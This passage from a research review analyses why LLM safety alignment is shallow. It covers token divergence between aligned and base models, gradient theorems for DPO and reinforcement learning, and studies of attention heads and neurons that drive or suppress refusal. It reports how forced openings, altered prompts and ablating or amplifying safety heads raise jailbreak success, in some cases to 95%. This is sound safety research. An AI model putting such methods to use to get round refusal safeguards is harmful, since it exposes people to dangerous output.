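Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues interpret them as signs that safety training had started to change the model's preferences but failed to finish. The count cannot support this by itself. A base-favored token is one whose probability is lower in the aligned model than in the base model. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so there must be some such tokens unless the two models' probabilities are identical, and successful training often lowers a token's probability. The comparison also pairs the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some differences may have nothing to do with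 post-training.

The row for ordinary instructions is more useful. Its count also falls with position, by about a sixth, compared with a little over a fifth for harmful requests. Lin and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that the differences between aligned and base models in general shrink as a response gets longer. Some of the early divergence that Qi and colleagues measured probably comes from the general change from a text predictor into an assistant. Most of the uncertainty about whether the base model will answer at all disappears once an answer has begun.

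### Decision points that an average can hide

A low average at late positions is weaker evidence of thin safety training than it seems. Suppose that an aligned model partway through a harmful answer has a 30% chance of breaking off to refuse at the start of each new sentence, that its base model has a 1% chance, and that the two agree about everything else. The divergence at the start of a sentence is

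0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.01) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.99) ≈ 0.78

and it is zero at every other token. If sentences average 20 tokens and begin at different positions in different answers, the average at any one position is only about 0.04. On a graph this would look like a flat line close to zero. Yet over five sentences the aligned model would refuse 83% of the time and the base model 5% of the time.

Llama-2-7B-Chat often complied after a forced opening, so it clearly does not recover this reliably. But the example is plausible, since researchers who traced the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku saw it recover at the same kind of sentence boundary. The late divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured is also more than ten times the average in the example, which is easily large enough to include rare but decisive disagreements.

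*EOPSA* (2026) provides direct evidence that divergence is concentrated at particular tokens. It compares a model in safety training with its teacher and sorts the tokens on which they diverge by their role in the response. Tokens that signal a change of course, an intention or a risk made up 29.0% of these tokens but 48.3% of the total divergence. On average, they diverged about 2.3 times as much as the other tokens, which were mostly stylistic. The other tokens still accounted for slightly more than half of the total, so a sum or average over all tokens largely measures style.

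Safety training does not always change the first tokens most. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write a short assessment of the request before stating its decision. The model diverges from its unaligned version throughout the assessment, most strongly around the token that states the decision, and the divergence then fades. In the models that Qi and colleagues studied, the decision comes in the opening tokens, so their measurements cannot show whether those tokens matter because they come first or because they state the decision.

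Some researchers have therefore begun to measure by token as well as by position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model assign to each token in the Instruct model's responses to harmful questions, then adds up the gaps for each word wherever it occurs. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calculates the average divergence at each of the first 512 positions, then subtracts the amount that a token's positions alone would predict from that token's divergence. This second analysis would reveal a refusal word that diverges strongly at position 200, which an average for that position would hide.

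High late divergence can also mislead, because it may have nothing to do with safety. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, points out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update that changes the opening will also change later predictions, perhaps only in style. A model could therefore show high late divergence and be no more likely than its base model to recover after harmful text. Young recommends measuring the probability of recovery directly, by giving the model harmful text of various lengths and recording how much probability it assigns to words that begin a refusal.

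This caution applies to *SAVeR²* (2026), the clearest report of deep divergence, which uses the same position-by-position average on a model trained to reason about safety before it answers. The divergence from the starting model stays high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data. The general data are a good control because a mere change of style would probably have shown up there too. But the test does not show that the model would recover from a harmful answer already under way.

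In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how much training lowered the log probability of each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe responses. With standard DPO, the average reduction between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than before. A staged version of the training raised the average reduction to 9.0. The starting models were chat models whose refusals others had removed, rather than models straight from pretraining. Even so, an effect this large between positions 20 and 100 suggests that the training changed more than the opening.

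The models trained with standard DPO still gave harmful answers in 34% to 60% of cases after a forced opening, compared with 82% to 89% before the training. DPO directly lowers the probability of the unsafe text, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to stop and refuse. The model can become much less likely to produce one particular harmful sentence and produce another harmful sentence instead.

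Bach and colleagues provide the best evidence that some preference for refusal survives past the opening. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they identified the base-favored tokens at each step and lowered their logits further, in proportion to the gap between the two models:

new logit = aligned logit − α × (base logit − aligned logit)

where α sets the strength. After a forced opening of four tokens, the share of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. This procedure has no separate information about what is harmful. It exaggerates whatever difference between the aligned and base models is already there, so a lean towards refusing must have been present in that difference, though it was often too weak to prevail unaided. The forced opening was short, and the experiment does not establish that the lean would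 still be there 50 tokens into a harmful answer. It does suggest that a small late divergence can contain a useful signal about safety.

This result fits easily with the opposition view, in which both tendencies remain active and continuation is slightly stronger. On the selection view, the model still assigns some probability to a character who refuses, and the procedure raises that probability. We cannot tell from output probabilities which description is correct.

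### Why training might stop at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Qi and colleagues consider an extreme case in which training reduces the first token's probability to zero but leaves the probability of the rest at one. The whole answer then has probability zero. The model would never produce it by itself, but would always complete it if someone supplied the first token.

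Training rarely penalises a model whose safety behaviour depends on its first few tokens, because the training examples seldom contain a partly written harmful answer. Gu and colleagues list three influences that also concentrate the effect of safety training at the start of a response: people put a refusal at the beginning of a reply, the KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes, and early tokens affect everything that follows.

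These arguments don't explain why the later tokens of a refusal would teach the model so little in supervised training. A demonstration contains the complete refusal, which may be long (one by Llama-2-7B-Chat that Qi and colleagues quote runs to 325 tokens), and the loss includes every token. Bach and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens over longer chains of dependency, but they argue for this decline without measuring it. Lyu and colleagues offer a more precise explanation in the form of a theorem.

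The theorem relies on a property that Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, after some position t_c, it always gives the next token in the text a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. In computer code, for instance, the opening of a line often leaves only one sensible ending. The theorem assumes that the property holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers used in safety training, so the base model is nearly certain how either kind of response continues after t_c.

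The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. When the logit of token i changes slightly, the probability of that token changes by p_i(1 − p_i) times as much, and the probability of any other token j changes by −p_i p_j times as much. These numbers form a matrix. If one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero, and small changes to the logits have almost no effect. Lyu and colleagues prove that if one token has probability at least 1 − ε, the squares of the entries add up to less than 2ε. This total equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues lie between zero and one, so the sum of their squares is at most the sum of the eigenvalues themselves. That sum is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², and this is less than 2ε.

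The network's weights affect probabilities only through the logits. If C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, the gradient of the probabilities at a late position is smaller than C√(2ε), and the gradient that a late token contributes to the supervised loss is smaller than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). The DPO gradient is a weighted difference between terms of this kind for the refusal and for the harmful answer, so a similar limit applies. In both cases, nearly all of the training signal comes from the early tokens.

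The proof must also cover many steps of training, because each update weakens the consistency a little, which raises ε and lets slightly more gradient through at the next step. Lyu and colleagues add up these changes and prove that, if the learning rate is low enough for the number of steps, the late predictions finish within a chosen distance of the base model's. Nearly certain predictions help keep the total change small because they produce little gradient and also shift little when gradients from the early tokens change the same weights. The aligned model therefore differs from its base model mainly before position t_c.

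In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the gradient is close to zero only when the model is nearly certain of the token.

| Probability of the correct token | Size of the gradient on its logit | Theorem's limit on the sum of squares (2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
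| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a late word 0.99, the gradient for the first word is 95 times as large. Qi and colleagues saw the same effect in the opposite case, when they fine-tuned a chat model on harmful answers. The losses and gradients were largest for the first few tokens, to which the chat model gave the lowest probabilities.

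Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities late in the response for 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then settled much nearer to 0.5 than to 0.99. At 0.5, the gradient is still more than half its size at the first word. The theorem's limit does not help there, because the sum of squares is below one for any set of probabilities.

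They acknowledge that this is only a "soft" version of their assumption, and point out that 0.5 is a high probability in ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That is a fair defence of the underlying idea, since the remaining gradient may teach the model one way of phrasing a refusal without making it more willing to refuse. But the argument is no longer a proof, and if the gradients are simply added, the later tokens contribute far more than the opening ones. In a refusal of 325 tokens, five opening tokens with gradients of 0.95 total 4.75, while 320 later tokens with gradients of 0.5 total 160.

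The opening could still dominate because nearly all refusals begin with the same few words, so the gradients for those words push the weights in the same direction across examples. The later wording varies with the request, and its gradients partly cancel. This explanation depends on the data being uniform and does not require the base model to be nearly certain about anything.

Measurements by Kumar and colleagues are a second reason for caution about the theorem. It covers DPO, but in their experiments DPO made unsafe tokens far less likely well beyond the opening of a response. These results don't refute the theorem, since its assumptions about certainty and learning rate may not have held, but they show that DPO doesn't always leave later predictions unchanged.

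Lyu and colleagues also predicted from autoregressive consistency that a model's next words should depend more on the text immediately before them than on their position in the response. They let a chat model get partway through a refusal, then forced a short turn towards compliance. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT both continued without returning to a refusal in more than 75% of cases. This is a generous count, because it includes any response with no stock refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. Still, the result fits poorly with a simple selection account, in which a long stretch of refusal should already have settled what kind of character is speaking. A defender of that account would have to say that the most recent words count for much more than the earlier ones.

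### Reinforcement learning on whole responses

The theorem and its proof do not cover online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own responses. Young analyses that case separately. The training objective is to minimise expected harm plus a KL penalty. Young defines h_t as the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens, which each new token may raise or lower. Young then proves that the gradient from position t equals the covariance between h_t and the direction in which the weights must move to make the chosen token more likely. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing about harm from that position.

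With only two choices, the result is easy to derive. Let q be the probability of taking the harmful branch, and let h_c and h_r be the expected harm after complying and after refusing. Expected harm is q·h_c + (1 − q)·h_r, and its gradient on the logit of complying is

q(1 − q)(h_c − h_r)

At the start of a response, with q = 0.5 and expected harms of 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is 0.2. Later in a harmful answer, if both likely next tokens lead to an expected harm of 0.9, the gradient is zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which further tokens no longer affect the harm of a response. Past that point, the reward does not move the model away from its base predictions. Young concludes that shallow alignment is optimal under the standard objective, and that better optimisation or more data would not deepen it.

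That conclusion is too strong for actual models. The gradient is exactly zero only if no continuation would change how harmful the response is. A response that starts to comply and then stops is usually less harmful than one that finishes, so a model with any chance of stopping has no strict horizon. Suppose it stops 1% of the time, with the same expected harms as before. The gradient is then 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.008, which is 25 times smaller than at the opening but not zero. Young also proves a graded version that fits this situation better, in which positions with little influence on harm receive a weak signal.

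The reward formula for the ideal aligned model gives a clearer test of whether shallowness is optimal. It applies to what follows a harmful opening just as it applies to a whole response. Suppose the base model recovers from such an opening 1% of the time, and a recovered response earns 5β more reward than a completed harmful one. The difference in reward multiplies the odds of recovery by e^5, or about 148, so the ideal aligned model would recover about 60% of the time. It would stay at 1% only if the reward model gave both responses the same score. Young recognises that a reward model may have such a horizon of its own, as an accident of its training data.

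How often the opening occurs doesn't change this ideal, because rarity reduces the expected reward and the KL penalty in the same proportion, but it matters a great deal when training has to learn from samples. If the model begins a harmful answer in one response out of 1,000, the late gradient of 0.008 shrinks to 0.000008 when averaged over all responses, and it may disappear in the noise. This example illustrates the argument of Qi and colleagues.

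Reinforcement learning can end up shallow in two ways. The reward may not distinguish a recovery from a completed harmful answer, in which case further optimisation of the same reward would be useless. Or the reward may distinguish them, but training almost never reaches the point where the difference matters. Starting some training responses partway through a harmful answer should then help. Qi and colleagues did something similar in supervised fine-tuning, where examples of recovery extended the divergence to later tokens, so the model could at least learn to recover from examples.

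## Attention heads that favour continuing and heads that favour refusing

Deng and colleagues searched Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for attention heads that favour continuing and others that favour refusing. Output probabilities cannot show whether a network has such separate parts.

The researchers first changed the form of the prompt while keeping the harmful request the same. With the ordinary form, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to requests from three benchmarks. With the altered form, its attack success rate (the share of requests that end in a harmful answer) was 16% on AdvBench, 26% on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave some harmful answers even with the ordinary form, and the altered form raised its attack success rate to 68% on MaliciousInstruct. Each request could therefore be written as two prompts that led to different behaviour,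 which patching requires.

### Ranking the heads

The team ranked heads by path patching. Let R be the model's next-token probabilities in the run where it refuses, C its probabilities in the run where it complies, and P its probabilities in a patched run, in which one head's activity comes from the other prompt. The score for a head is

score = KL(R ‖ C) − KL(R ‖ P)

The first term is the whole gap between refusing and complying, and the second is the gap that remains after patching. Deng and colleagues take a high score to mean that the head has brought the output back towards refusal.

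The formula does not match the procedure they describe. They write that the patched run is the refusing run with one head's activity copied in from the complying run. A head with no effect would leave the refusing run as it was, so the second term would be zero and the head would get the highest possible score. Suppose the whole gap is 4:

| | Complying activity copied into the refusing run (as described) | Refusing activity copied into the complying run |
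|---|---|---|
| Head with no effect | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Head that accounts for the whole gap | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

Only the right-hand column gives a sensible ranking. It is also the direction used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which Deng and colleagues cite for the method. They probably ran the experiment correctly but described it wrongly. Most heads in their results score close to zero, whereas the described procedure would put most heads near the maximum. Switching off the heads they selected also had clear effects, while switching off random heads had almost none.

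The direction of copying still affects what the ranking means, because copying from the refusing run tests whether a head's activity is sufficient for refusal, while copying from the complying run tests whether it is necessary. Deng and colleagues also don't say at which token positions they copied activity, which matters when two prompts differ in form. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to settle both the direction and the positions.

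### Switching heads off and turning them up

Most of the highest-ranked heads in Llama were in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of 32. Deng and colleagues took the top ten and set each one's output to zero while the model answered the altered prompts. They called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. They then switched off up to three heads of one kind together, and in a separate experiment multiplied the heads' output by five.

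| Llama-2-7B-Chat, three heads changed | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

The paper gives the starting attack success rate on JailbreakBench as 24% in some results and 26% in others. Amplifying a single continuation head raised attack success on AdvBench to 53.9%. Using more heads did not always strengthen the effect, and three safety heads gave a slightly worse result on JailbreakBench than two. In Qwen, scaling the two kinds of head also moved attack success in opposite directions.

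The opposition view predicts this pattern when both kinds of head are active on the same input. However, the largest effects come from amplification, for which there is no comparison with random heads. In the ablations, which include that comparison, the continuation heads appear much less powerful. With them removed, the model still gave harmful answers to 44% of MaliciousInstruct requests, and it gave four fewer harmful answers to the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

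The ablation and amplification results are more consistent than they look. Switching a head off lowers its scale by one, and amplifying it fivefold raises its scale by four. If each unit multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor, the ablation results would imply that amplifying the continuation heads raises those odds about 5-fold on AdvBench, 2.5-fold on JailbreakBench and 10-fold on MaliciousInstruct. The measured increases are about 9-fold, 5-fold and 8-fold. So amplification mostly magnifies a modest effect these heads already have. The same calculation badly overestimates the benefit of amplifying the safety heads on AdvBench, which fits the team's observation that this benefit levels off beyond a factor of about four.

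Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on the three benchmarks, then reported their effect on the same benchmarks. They did not select the random heads this way, so some of the difference between the sorted and random heads may be luck. It is unlikely to be all luck, because the effects agree across benchmarks and reverse when the heads are amplified.

### Recognising harm and carrying out a refusal

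A safety head might detect that a request is harmful, or it might help produce the refusal after another part of the model has detected the harm. To distinguish these roles, Deng and colleagues asked the models to say whether each request was harmful, "yes" or "no", instead of answering it. This approach followed Zhao and colleagues (2025), who had found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

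| Share of harmful requests judged harmful | Safety heads off | No change | × 4 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.5% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 97.1% | 57.1% | 44.6% |

In Llama, the safety heads seem to recognise harm. Without them, the model missed nearly half of the harmful requests. When they were amplified by a factor of five, it still judged only 2% of harmless requests harmful, so amplifying them doesn't make it answer "yes, this is harmful" to everything. In Qwen, switching the heads off made no difference, so recognition must happen elsewhere. Deng and colleagues conclude that Qwen's safety heads carry out refusal, and that amplifying them turns a correct "yes" into a "no" that expresses refusal.

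That last step is less secure, because strong amplification may just garble the judgement. The results on harmless requests can't rule this out, since Qwen already answered "no" to all of them. A simple test would be to swap the meanings of the two answers. If the heads express refusal, amplifying them should still produce "no", even when "no" means harmful.

Deng and colleagues also built a defence, HCS, on this contrast. It amplifies both kinds of head threefold and uses a contrast between them to steer the model's output, with a coefficient that sets the strength. At the best settings, attack success on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct was 11% and 10% for Llama, and 9% and 7% for Qwen. They chose those settings on the same two benchmarks, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the defence works. But even at the weakest of the four settings they tried, attack success for Llama was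 20% on JailbreakBench and 28% on MaliciousInstruct, down from 58% on the latter without the defence. They then trained ordinary copies of the models to imitate the steered ones, so that the copies would not need the intervention.

The random-head ablations suggest that the choice of heads matters to such a defence, although switching heads off differs from contrasting amplified ones. The defence's success is weak evidence that the heads are named correctly, since steering away from any group of heads that promotes compliance should reduce harmful answers.

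### What makes a head a continuation head

Deng and colleagues named the heads after their effect on attack success. Attack success is a single number, so any head that affects it must raise or lower it, and sorting heads by the direction of their effect will almost always produce two opposing groups. Softmax probabilities also sum to one, so a head that raises the logits of compliant words lowers the probability of refusing ones, even if the head has nothing to do with safety. A model that had selected a helpful character, or one that training had thoroughly rebuilt, would also contain both kinds of head.

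A continuation head might promote compliance by extending text plausibly, as its name implies. Or it might help the model follow instructions, keep to a requested format or agree with the user, all of which post-training encourages. Checking this would require text with no request in it, such as a news article or a story. If switching off the continuation heads made the model worse at extending such text, that would be evidence that they do something learned in pretraining.

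The lack of a comparison with the base models is more serious. The team could have begun one by switching off the same heads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are both publicly available. Without that comparison, the claim that one of the opposing influences comes from pretraining is still a hypothesis.

The evaluation is narrow too. Deng and colleagues stopped each response after 32 tokens, reasoning that it is usually clear early on whether a model will refuse or continue. A response that starts to comply but breaks off in the second or third sentence would count as a safety failure, so the experiments can't show whether the safety heads act later in a response. The two models, from 2023 and 2024, each have about seven billion parameters, and all the jailbreaks used one kind of prompt.

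### Earlier searches for safety heads

Researchers found heads that support refusal before anyone paired them with heads that oppose it. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored every head in Llama-2-7B-Chat by how much disabling it changed the model's predictions on a harmful request. Disabling the highest-scoring head for each request raised average attack success from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model that other developers built on the same base model, it rose from 27% to 55%. Across whole benchmarks, head 26 in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B-Chat stood out, while most of the other 1,023 heads had little effect. With Meta's official prompt format and a system prompt, the model refused every harmful request, but disabling a safety head raised attack success above 30%.

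The results depended heavily on how the team disabled the heads. The method that worked so well spread a head's attention evenly over all earlier tokens, so that the head passed on an average of them. The team also tried shrinking a head's output almost to zero, much as Deng and colleagues did. The table shows how much each method raised attack success, averaged over groups of one to five heads that the team had selected for a whole benchmark.

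| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attention spread evenly | +68 points | +63 points |
| Output removed | +2 points | 0 points |

The two methods also picked almost entirely different heads, so this doesn't compare two treatments of the same head. Zhou and colleagues think that safety heads extract crucial information from the request, and that redundancy elsewhere in the network can hide a head's importance when its output is removed. Alternatively, a misleading signal may do more damage than no signal. In that case refusal would not normally depend on the head, although a fault in the head could still break refusal.

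Zhou and colleagues gave the aligned model the base model's attention weights and kept all its other weights, and it remained nearly as safe as before. So whatever attention contributes to refusal, it can contribute with its pretrained weights, and the changes that made the model refuse must be largely in the other weights. This contradicts the usual picture, in which fine-tuning adds safety heads to a model that already has continuation heads. The experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning had changed the attention weights, and the researchers did not look for heads that favour continuing.

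Other searches start from the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests in the residual stream and influences refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined the eight heads that write most strongly to this direction. Adding adversarial text to the prompt shifted these heads' attention away from the harmful request and sharply reduced their contribution to the direction.

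Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, developed this into an explanation of jailbreaks that needs no continuation heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared heads' activity on requests that the models refused and on successful jailbreaks of the same requests. Some heads that normally signal refusal became less active under attack, while others stayed active or became more so. On ordinary harmful requests, they then pushed the output of the heads that had become less active away from refusal. Doing this to eight heads raised attack success from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, whereas doing it to about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%.

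This is a strong result with a good control, but the intervention subtracts part of the refusal direction from the heads' output, which actively pushes against refusal rather than just switching the heads off. Yin, Han and Li claim only that suppressing these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, and they say real attacks may also work in other ways. Their account is compatible with competition between continuing and refusing, since something must favour the harmful answer once the refusal signal has gone. But it shows that a jailbreak could succeed by weakening refusal without strengthening continuation.

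Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction. In Llama-2, several of the same heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests tested, and disabling more of the highest-ranked heads generally produced more harmful answers. However, the ranking uses the absolute value of the output, so it cannot separate the two kinds of head that Deng and colleagues describe, and a head that strongly opposed refusal would rank as high as one that promoted it equally strongly.

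They also showed that refusal need not depend on a few heads. They trained the models further on refusals while randomly switching off half of the heads at each step, so that the models could not rely on any small group. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more gradually as they disabled heads. The success rates of four published attacks on Llama-2 fell from between 38% and 100% to below 1%. These results are compared with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training rather than from spreading refusal over more heads.

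These studies disagree about where the heads are, and two more add to the disagreement. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that contribute to a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions the model can't answer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied reasoning models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, and selected heads that attend to the reasoning section when it is empty.

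| Study | What the method picks out | Where the heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Heads whose faulty attention changes the model's predictions | Llama-2: above all, layer 2 |
| Yin, Han and Li | Heads whose refusal signal drops under attack | Llama-2 and Llama-3: mostly layers 0–3 |
| *When Thinking Backfires* | Heads that attend to an empty reasoning section | Mainly lower layers |
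| Huang and colleagues | Heads with a large output along the refusal direction | Llama-2: middle and upper layers, including 12 and 16 |
| Deng and colleagues | Heads that shift the output when patched | Llama-2: mainly layers 15–17 and 25–27 |
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Heads that contribute to a shared refusal direction | Llama and Qwen: last fifth of the layers; Gemma: spread out |

Differences in method probably explain much of this. A head in layer 2 can affect refusal only by changing what later layers compute, so its effect will appear when researchers disturb it and let the change spread through those layers. Deng and colleagues describe holding every other component fixed while they patched a head. Taken literally, that measures only the head's direct effect on the output, which favours late heads. Early heads may process the request, and late heads may use the result to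 influence the output. If so, the number of safety heads a study finds depends on which stage it measures, and finding one influential head does not show that this head produces refusal alone.

### Opposition in other models and tasks

None of these studies repeats Deng and colleagues' experiment exactly, but several look for mechanisms that act against refusal. *ASGuard* (2025) had already suggested that safety heads may have opposites that particular jailbreaks exploit. The closest independent support comes from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models by Yin, Leong and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, based on its internal activity at each token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few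 tokens before the answer.

To find the cause, the team passed each head's output at that point through the classifier separately. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. When the team switched off a group selected at a 3% threshold, attack success fell below 10%, compared with 31% to 32% on JailbreakBench before the change for two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The team cautions that a head may serve several purposes, that models can compensate for a lost head, and that removing many heads can make the text collapse.

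These heads fit the idea that continuing and refusing compete, but they may not have acquired their role in pretraining. The collapse occurs at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning section, a format that post-training introduces. Cutting the reasoning short made the collapse smaller and refusals more common, and better-aligned reasoning models showed little or no collapse. Reasoning training may therefore have created, or at least strengthened, the influence that overrides refusal.

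A harmless habit, such as answering a multiple-choice question with a letter, can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which models often answer even though they would refuse an open question. In a Llama model, switching off the heads that favour the answer letters raised a measure of the probability of refusing from about 0.7% to 5%. Switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect, and the result was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because lowering the probability of the letters raises the probability of every other token. In this case an instruction about the form of the answer competes with refusal, so a head that opposes refusal need not reflect a general tendency to continue text.

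*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies responses with a forced opening, presents the strongest challenge to the idea that some heads are dedicated to continuing and others to refusing. The aligned models represented the requests as harmful just as strongly when they complied as when they refused. Blocking the early response's attention to the forced opening raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not. A base model without safety training depended on the opening in the same way. The paper concludes that the opening sustains compliance through ordinary dependence on earlier text, without actively suppressing refusal, and that refusal is a fallback whose strength varies between models.

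That base-model control supplies some of what Deng and colleagues' experiments lack. It suggests that the tendency to continue is present before safety training and works in much the same way afterwards. It also favours a weaker form of the opposition view, in which continuing and refusing compete for the next token but no component specifically suppresses refusal. The study found no single direction, layer or head whose removal selectively eliminated refusal, and heavier ablation only turned the text into nonsense. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Zhou and colleagues got from one head, unless those effects came from the misleading signal the head was sending.

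## Neurons and gates that turn a request into a refusal

Feed-forward neurons far outnumber attention heads, with 350,208 in Qwen3-4B, a small chat model from Alibaba. Ablating each neuron separately would be slow, so researchers need a faster way to choose candidates. Liu, Li and Wu (2026) present one in *Perturbation Probing* and use it to argue that some chat models refuse through a small group of neurons that counteract a tendency learned in pretraining.

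### A score for each neuron

The score starts from the refusal gap:

refusal gap = average logit of refusing first words − average logit of complying first words

When the gap is positive, refusing words score higher. The sign of the gap correctly predicted what Qwen, Llama and Gemma models went on to write for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

A token's logit is the product of the final residual stream and a fixed vector for that token. Take the average vector of the refusing words, subtract the average vector of the complying words, and the result is a single direction, d, along which the stream determines the gap. If w is the vector that a neuron adds to the stream per unit of activity, then apart from normalisation and any effect on later layers, one extra unit moves the gap by

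push = d · w

The push depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. To find out which neurons respond to harm, Liu and colleagues ran each harmful request in two versions, one plain and one altered so that the model was less likely to recognise the harmful words. A neuron's score is its push multiplied by the change in its activity between the two versions. Three invented neurons show what this picks out:

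| Neuron | Push | Activity, plain request | Activity, altered request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 1 | −0.08 |

Neuron A ranks high because altering the request reduces the gap by 1.5 through that neuron alone. Neuron C's activity changes more, but it has almost no influence on the choice of first word. Neuron B supports refusal as much as A does on the plain request, but it ranks low because its activity doesn't change. Activation patching fails to detect such neurons for the same reason. The score also excludes a neuron's effects through later layers, so it favours neurons near the output.

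Liu and colleagues selected the 50 neurons with the largest absolute scores, nearly all of which were in the last fifth of the network. They call the 22 with a positive push "gatekeepers" that promote refusal, and the 28 with a negative push "amplifiers" that suppress compliance. Both groups support refusal when the request is harmful. The amplifiers can do this because their activity can be negative, and negative activity times a negative push raises the gap. If something in Qwen3-4B pulls towards compliance, it lies outside these 50 neurons.

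### What fifty neurons control

The 50 neurons make up 0.014% of the total. Switching them off cut the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them. Switching off 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%, and 50 from early layers by 0.7%. Copying the 50 neurons' activity from harmful requests into harmless ones reproduced 89.5% of the gap, and the model refused all six harmless requests the team tried. The neurons are therefore necessary for most of the gap and nearly sufficient for it. But they may only pass on a judgement from earlier layers, as the late neuron does in Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit, even though it can produce "Prize" on its own.

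On 200 new harmful prompts, the same ablation cut the gap by 56.6%, so the result generalises well. It is less certain how many neurons are needed. On the new prompts, ablating the top ten reduced the gap by only 1.8% and ablating the top 20 reduced it by 39.7%, but the same paper's comparison with other ranking methods reports a 56.2% reduction from ten neurons. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

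A change in logits does not necessarily change whether a model complies with harmful requests, so Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench with the 50 neurons turned off. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases. In 296 cases, a warning about harm, with no useful instructions, replaced a stock refusal. Another 96 responses became hedged or unclear, and only three counted as harmful compliance, all with disclaimers about illegality. For example, the model's normal response to a request for help with hacking is that it is unable to assist and that hacking is illegal and unethical. With the neurons off, the response begins with the illegality and then describes the legal consequences.

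The unclear responses are more worrying than the warnings. Some began a story or an article before turning away from the request, and one opened with a title that called climate change a myth. The effect also varied by subject. The refusal became firmer on seven of 17 suicide-related requests, apparently because the ablation had removed neurons that soften the wording.

By switching off more and more neurons, Liu and colleagues distinguish three layers of safety behaviour in Qwen3-4B:

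1. Stock refusals, which largely disappear once the first 50 neurons are off.
2. Warnings that a request is illegal or dangerous, which survived the loss of 500 neurons.
3. Factual arguments against harmful premises, which appeared beyond about 200 neurons and survived every condition in that experiment.

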